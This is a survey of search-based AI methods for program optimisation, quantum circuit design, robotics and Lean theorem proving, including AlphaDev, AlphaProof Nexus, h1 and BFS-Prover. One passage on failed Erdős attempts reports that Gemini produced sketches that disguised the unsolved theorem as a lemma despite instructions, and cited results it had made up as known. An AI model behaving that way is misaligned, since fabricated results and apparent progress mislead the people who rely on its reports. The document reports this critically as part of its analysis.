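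The reward is also higher for faster programs. For programs that always execute the same instructions in order, AlphaDev counts the instructions. For programs with branches, it measures the running time, because the instructions executed depend on the input and program length is a poor guide to speed. Measuring is slow, so a second value function predicts the running time during the search. AlphaDev had to measure fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated.

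In the table, the instruction counts come from runs that rewarded short programs, and the time savings come from separate runs that rewarded speed.

| Task | Human benchmark (instructions) | AlphaDev (instructions) | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort exactly 3 elements | 18 | 17 | – |
| Sort exactly 4 elements | 28 | 28 | – |
| Sort exactly 5 elements | 46 | 42 | – |
| Sort up to 3 elements | 33 | 21 | 3.9% |
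| Sort up to 4 elements | 66 | 37 | 5.3% |
| Sort up to 5 elements | 115 | 63 | 5.8% |
| Decode an integer in Google's data format | 31 | 27 | 67% |

One of AlphaDev's new tricks saves one instruction when sorting three elements. A standard routine first puts B and C in order, so that B ≤ C, and later computes the smallest of A, B and C. AlphaDev's routine computes only the smaller of A and B, which gives the same result because C can't be smaller than B. An exhaustive search that took more than three days confirmed that, within the rules of the game, no routine for three elements has fewer than 17 instructions.

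### How much did AlphaDev add?

The routines for three, four and five elements became part of LLVM's standard C++ library, the first change to that part of the library in over a decade. Mankowitz and colleagues report improvements of up to 70% for sequences of five elements and about 1.7% for sequences of more than 250,000. The short routines are only a small part of a long sort, so speeding them up has little effect on the total time.

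Even the 70% gain came only partly from something new. Mankowitz and colleagues attribute it partly to the trick with A, B and C, and partly to code without branches, which human-designed sorting networks already produced. Compared with those networks, AlphaDev saved one instruction out of 18 when sorting three elements.

A critical reply, *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023), timed AlphaDev's three-element sorting routine against a simple one written in C/C++. AlphaDev's routine took about 6% longer once the overhead of the test was subtracted. The figures come from a single run with one compiler, and a difference this small can easily depend on the compiler and processor.

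*Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025) reports much larger gains, with merge sort running about twice as fast on already sorted lists. The speedup measures the benefit of adding AlphaDev's routines to merge sort, but other good routines for short sequences might help nearly as much.

The most useful test for the question of rare successes compares AlphaDev with random editing. Mankowitz and colleagues built a version of AlphaDev that makes random changes to a program and usually keeps those that improve it, and gave it at least as much computation as the original. Starting from an empty program, the random version failed to find the best routines for a fixed number of elements and found no solution for variable numbers. It tried 31 trillion programs in the worst case, while the original AlphaDev never needed more than 12 million.

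When random editing started instead from a good human program, it matched AlphaDev on all three fixed-length tasks with less computation. AlphaDev still found faster programs for the variable-length tasks, but there random editing could optimise only program length, because measuring running time after every edit would have taken too long. So the learned search was most valuable when no good starting program was available, or when the true goal was slow to measure.

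### Quantum circuits with hidden solutions

In *Unitary Synthesis of Clifford+T Circuits with Reinforcement Learning*, Rietsch, Dubey and colleagues (2024) used Gumbel AlphaZero to design quantum circuits. A quantum circuit is a sequence of basic operations called gates, and a matrix describes its overall effect. The task is to find a short circuit that produces a given matrix.

The researchers generate each training problem by building a random circuit and computing its matrix. The agent sees the matrix but not the circuit. It adds one gate at a time, losing a point for each, and at every step sees the matrix of the part still missing, much as AlphaTensor sees the remaining array. Unlike AlphaTensor, it doesn't imitate the hidden circuit, which is there to guarantee that a solution exists. Training circuits have 3 to 60 gates, or up to 40 if they use five qubits (the quantum counterpart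 of bits), so some problems are easy enough to solve from the start.

Training took about 7 to 14 days, depending on the number of qubits. For each test problem, the researchers ran 256 searches in parallel and kept the best circuit. The agent solved all the random problems that had few gates, but its success rate was much lower for long circuits on four or five qubits.

Compared with specialised programs, the agent was slow on easy problems and fast on some hard ones. For the Toffoli gate, a standard three-qubit operation, it took 26 seconds, while a program called Synthetiq took 0.24. On a harder circuit that combines two Toffoli gates, the agent took 19 seconds. Synthetiq found no solution within 800 seconds, and another program needed almost two hours, though its circuit used 11 of the resource-intensive T gates instead of the agent's 12. These times exclude the agent's training, which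 is worthwhile only if people use the agent for many circuits.

### Best-of-100 instead of a tree

Expert iteration doesn't require tree search. In *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026), Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues used a simpler search to train a simulated robot to unload four boxes from a truck within 80 seconds.

At each decision, the policy proposes 100 movements. A simulator plays out the first 20 time steps of each and rejects those that fail. The search ranks the others by the reward so far plus a value network's estimate of the remaining reward, then executes the best one. After 1,000 new unloading problems, the researchers train the policy and the value network on the results and repeat.

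This search can only choose among the movements the policy proposes, so their variety matters. To test this, the researchers trained two starting policies on equally large sets of examples from a planning program. One set had one movement per situation, while the other had ten movements per situation but covered fewer situations. In one illustrated case, ten samples from the first policy all approached the same grasp, while ten from the second reached three of the four possible grasps.

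Expert iteration made the more varied policy faster at unloading. The less varied policy completed more of its tasks but hardly became faster, because its 100 proposals were too similar for the search to find much improvement. In a simpler artificial task, raising the number of samples from 10 to 100 also did little to recover options that a policy had stopped proposing.

Random noise was a poor substitute for varied examples. It gave the search more options at first, but the movements became jerkier and performance fell in later rounds, probably because the policy learned to imitate the noise. Collecting the varied examples took about 30 times as much computation as collecting the ordinary ones.

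## AlphaProof Nexus: trained search against a general model with a proof checker

HyperTree Proof Search, AlphaProof and the small open systems all train a model to write Lean tactics and then search over those tactics. By 2026, general language models could also draft a Lean proof, read the compiler's error messages and try again, with no search tree or special training. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus helps to show how much trained search still adds, because its agents use the same general model, some with AlphaProof and some without. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, tested it on open research problems.

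### One language model, four agents

An agent starts from a Lean file that states the theorem and has the placeholder `sorry` instead of a proof. If nobody knows whether a conjecture is true, the file leaves the answer open, and the agent chooses true or false and proves its choice. A file that compiles but still contains `sorry` is a proof sketch. All four agents use Gemini 3.1 Pro to turn sketches into complete proofs:

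- **The basic agent** runs a loop. Gemini reasons in text and edits the file, and Lean returns any errors after each edit. If gaps remain at the end of an episode, Gemini adds a comment on what it has learned, and the next episode continues from that file.
- **The agent with AlphaProof** can also send gaps to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message.
- **The evolutionary agent** runs several loops that draw on a shared pool of sketches and add new ones to it.
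- **The full agent** combines the pool with AlphaProof.

The pool needs a way to rank unfinished sketches, but Lean can only tell whether a proof is complete. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, therefore compares seven sketches at a time for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the system converts the rankings into Elo ratings. From the 64 sketches with the highest ratings, it picks the one with the highest

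q + 0.2 · √V / (1 + v)

where q is the sketch's rating on a scale from 0 to 1, v is the number of times the system has already picked it, and V is the total for all 64. This is PUCT without a prior, and it chooses among whole drafts instead of tactics. If V is 100, a sketch with a rating of 0.9 and 20 visits scores about 1.0. A new sketch with a rating of only 0.3 scores 2.3, so the system tries the new one first.

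AlphaProof has a smaller role here than in its own system, typically with 400 simulations per gap and no test-time reinforcement learning. A run on Erdős problem 125 shows how it works with Gemini. The problem concerns sums of two numbers, one written with only 0s and 1s in base 3 and the other with only 0s and 1s in base 4. The question is whether these sums always make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N as N grows. Gemini proposed that the answer is no and divided the proof into four lemmas. AlphaProof proved three of them in ten minutes. Gemini then broke the fourth into smaller lemmas, using places where a power of 3 is close to a power of 4, and AlphaProof proved all the remaining gaps in under three minutes.

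### Nine of 353 Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators posed hundreds of problems that are still open. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full agent on all 353 that had a Lean version at the time, with a limit of 3,000 episodes per problem. It solved nine, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars each. Two of the nine are parts of a question from 1970, and two others are variants of the listed problems. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* compares this rate with mathematician Terence Tao's estimate that AI succeeds on 1 to 2% of Erdős problems.

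The full agent also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Gemini had translated these into Lean, so the agent first had to prove that each formal definition gave the correct first terms of its sequence. People then reviewed the statements it had proved.

The cost per solved Erdős problem leaves out the 344 failures. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the highest-rated sketches from a sample of these failures. Many left the whole difficulty in one unproved lemma that was just the theorem slightly reworded, even when the prompt told Gemini not to do this. Others relied on results that Gemini had made up and presented as known. The raters evidently had trouble telling real progress from apparent progress, much as a value function does. Lean prevented such sketches from counting as proofs.

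### The basic agent on the same nine problems

Tsoukalas and colleagues then tested all four agents on the nine solved problems. The basic agent solved all nine when given 100 independent attempts per problem.

The researchers compared how often each agent succeeded on six of the problems and how much its successes cost. The full agent cost between a fifth and half as much as the basic agent on problems 125 and 138, but about twice as much on the other four. Adding only AlphaProof to the basic agent made it more efficient on two of the six and made little difference on the rest. These costs exclude AlphaProof's own computation, about $60 per problem, but including it would not change the overall comparison.

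Neither AlphaProof's tree search alone nor the basic loop with two smaller Gemini models solved any of the nine. A strong general model therefore mattered more than the search method. But AlphaProof ran without the test-time training it had needed for its Olympiad proofs, so the comparison did not test its strongest form.

The team chose these nine problems because the full agent had already solved them. The comparison therefore can't show whether there are problems that only the basic agent can solve, or how many of the 353 it would have solved. This choice favours the full agent, which makes the basic agent's nine out of nine more impressive.

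*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) retested six of the problems with the same Gemini model. The h1 system is also a plain loop, but it has better tools for searching Lean's library and checking proof fragments. It runs a single attempt for longer instead of starting several. The table covers the five problems that h1 and both AlphaProof Nexus agents solved at least once.

| System | Solve rate | Mean cost of a success |
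|---|---|---|
| h1, one long attempt | 82.5% | $121 |
| Basic agent, three attempts | 75.4% | $191 |
| Full agent | 76% | $317 |

h1 missed problem 125, where all 16 of its attempts ended with Lean running out of time, so the full agent kept its advantage on one of the hardest problems. The costs in the table count only successful runs. With failures included, h1 spent an average of $138 to reach the same solve rate.

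Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, gave the 492 integer-sequence conjectures to a simple agent with a command line and a text editor. With Claude Opus 4.8, it resolved 147, while the full agent resolved 44. Both spent roughly $10 per success. Claude was about three months newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the gain may come from the model rather than the simpler design. Nobody reviewed the 147 statements for translation errors, and faulty statements are often easier to settle. Still, a more elaborate version of Adamczewski's agent, with subagents and a persistent memory, did no better on a random subset of 100 conjectures.

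### Trained provers without MCTS

Specially trained provers have also become simpler. *BFS-Prover* argues that a strong policy can prove theorems without MCTS or a value function. Its best-first search gives a state that took L tactics to reach the score

(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) / L^α

where each p is the probability the policy gave to one tactic. If α = 0, every further tactic lowers the score, so the search avoids long proofs. Suppose one path has two tactics with probability 0.2 each, and another has ten tactics with probability 0.5 each. Their scores are −3.2 and −6.9, so the search continues the short path. With α = 0.5, the scores become −2.28 and −2.19, and it continues the long one.

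The policy improved through ten rounds of expert iteration on about 900,000 statements. Each round discarded statements that the current policy could prove with its most confident tactics, which kept easy proofs from dominating the training data. A final stage used Lean's error messages to train the policy to prefer each tactic in a proof over one that Lean had rejected in the same state. With 2,048 searches per problem, this stage raised the miniF2F score only from 70.4% to 70.8%.

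The paper's comparison with other provers is weak evidence against MCTS. The only MCTS system scored 63.5%, but it had a twelfth of BFS-Prover's search budget and used a different model and training data. Two others used best-first search with a value function and scored 65.9% and 68.4%, one of them with twice BFS-Prover's budget. The results show that a prover can do well without a value function. To compare the search methods, researchers would have to run MCTS and best-first search with the same policy.

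In *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search*, Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025) kept best-first search for BFS-Prover-V2 but changed the training. They used about three million statements and ran roughly ten million searches per round. The policy trained only on tactics it gave a moderate probability, because it had nothing left to learn from very probable ones, and very improbable ones were often needlessly complicated.

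When progress stalled, the current model solved all the old problems again, often with shorter proofs. A fresh copy of the base model then trained on a selection of these proofs. Its score dropped at first, then rose above the previous model's peak after more rounds of search and training.

The 32-billion-parameter version reached 86.1% on miniF2F. Even here, a general model helped a lot. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro to divide theorems into lemmas raised the score to 95.1%, which is 22 more of the 244 problems.

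### Whole proofs and Lean's error messages

Among whole-proof models, Xin and colleagues list miniF2F scores of 99.6% for ByteDance's Seed-Prover and 92.2% for Goedel-Prover-V2, the latter with 8,192 attempts per problem. When Goedel-Prover-V2 could correct its own proofs, it reached 92.6% with only 1,024 attempts, though each attempt could include more than one draft.

A model that writes a whole proof without seeing the intermediate states can produce a very long one. In one contest problem, f(n) = n − 3 for n ≥ 1,000 and f(n) = f(f(n + 5)) for smaller n, and the task is to prove that f(84) = 997. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 wrote more than 2,000 lines of separate calculations. BFS-Prover-V2 proved it with one tactic, `simp [h₁, h₀]`, which applies the two rules until the claim simplifies to something obviously true.

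The distinction between whole-proof models and agents has since become less clear. Kripner and Straka point out that Seed-Prover relies heavily on Lean's feedback, and *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes the later Seed-Prover 1.5 as trained to call tools.

Kripner and Straka don't think the success of these models proves that tree search is obsolete. A large language model can write proofs as ordinary text without adaptation, whereas a system like theirs needs specially structured training data and a close connection to Lean. They call it an open question whether search with small models can compete with large general models at equal compute, and suggest that combining the two may work best.

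The tests of AlphaProof Nexus and h1 don't answer this question, because they count the cost of running the models but not of training them. The same problem affects comparisons between trained provers. NanoProof started from scratch, while both versions of BFS-Prover started from Qwen2.5 models. Kripner and Straka estimate that pretraining such a model takes around 10²⁴ operations, which the provers' reported budgets leave out.

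### General models in late 2026

By late 2026, general models in simple loops had scored higher than the published results of specially trained provers on several benchmarks. The table combines results from Moalla and colleagues with scores listed in *MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026). Budgets and release dates differ, so the table shows the state of the field but doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

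| Problems | General model in h1 | Specially trained prover |
|---|---|---|
| 100 research conjectures with known solutions | 78 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 50 (AlphaProof) |
| 100 algebra problems at PhD-exam level or above | 90 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 34 (Leanstral 1.5) |
| 23 theorems at PhD-exam level | 14 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 6 (Aristotle, unvalidated) |
| 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam | 12 (GPT-5.2) | 11 (Seed-Prover 1.5) |

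The cost has also fallen sharply. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open model, matched AlphaProof's 50 research conjectures with a spending limit of about $0.30 per problem. With GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 proved all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad for about $8 each. It also settled eight of 236 problems that a public collection listed as open. Some of its other proofs exposed mistakes in the collection. For example, it disproved the collection's version of the Poincaré conjecture because the formal statement omitted a necessary condition.

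The design of the loop still matters. With the same Gemini 3 Flash model and a $20 limit per problem, h1 solved 69 of 100 Putnam problems, while another simple system, AxProverBase, solved 18. AxProverBase rewrites the whole proof after each round of feedback, whereas h1 makes small edits and can look things up. The prompt also made a difference on six open Erdős problems, where one attempt with detailed instructions, including one not to give up, did better than six attempts with one-line instructions.

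Planning sometimes helps too. MerLean-Prover has Claude Opus 4.7 write a plan of lemmas and revise it after failures. It proved 10 of the 23 exam-level theorems at about $118 per success, while the same model in h1 proved 9 at about $44.

A general model can also direct a tree search. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* tested this on proofs that programs meet their specifications. In the better version of the search, each branch kept the full record of an agent's work so far. The search solved more problems of medium difficulty than a plain loop and used fewer tokens, but the plain loop did better on the hardest problems, which needed long, uninterrupted work.

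None of these results shows whether developers used tree search to train the Gemini, GPT and Claude models tested. The experiments start from finished models, and a model that now works without a search tree could still have learned from proofs that a tree search found. Moalla and colleagues describe most frontier models as black boxes, though DeepSeek disclosed that it tried MCTS while developing R1 and abandoned it.
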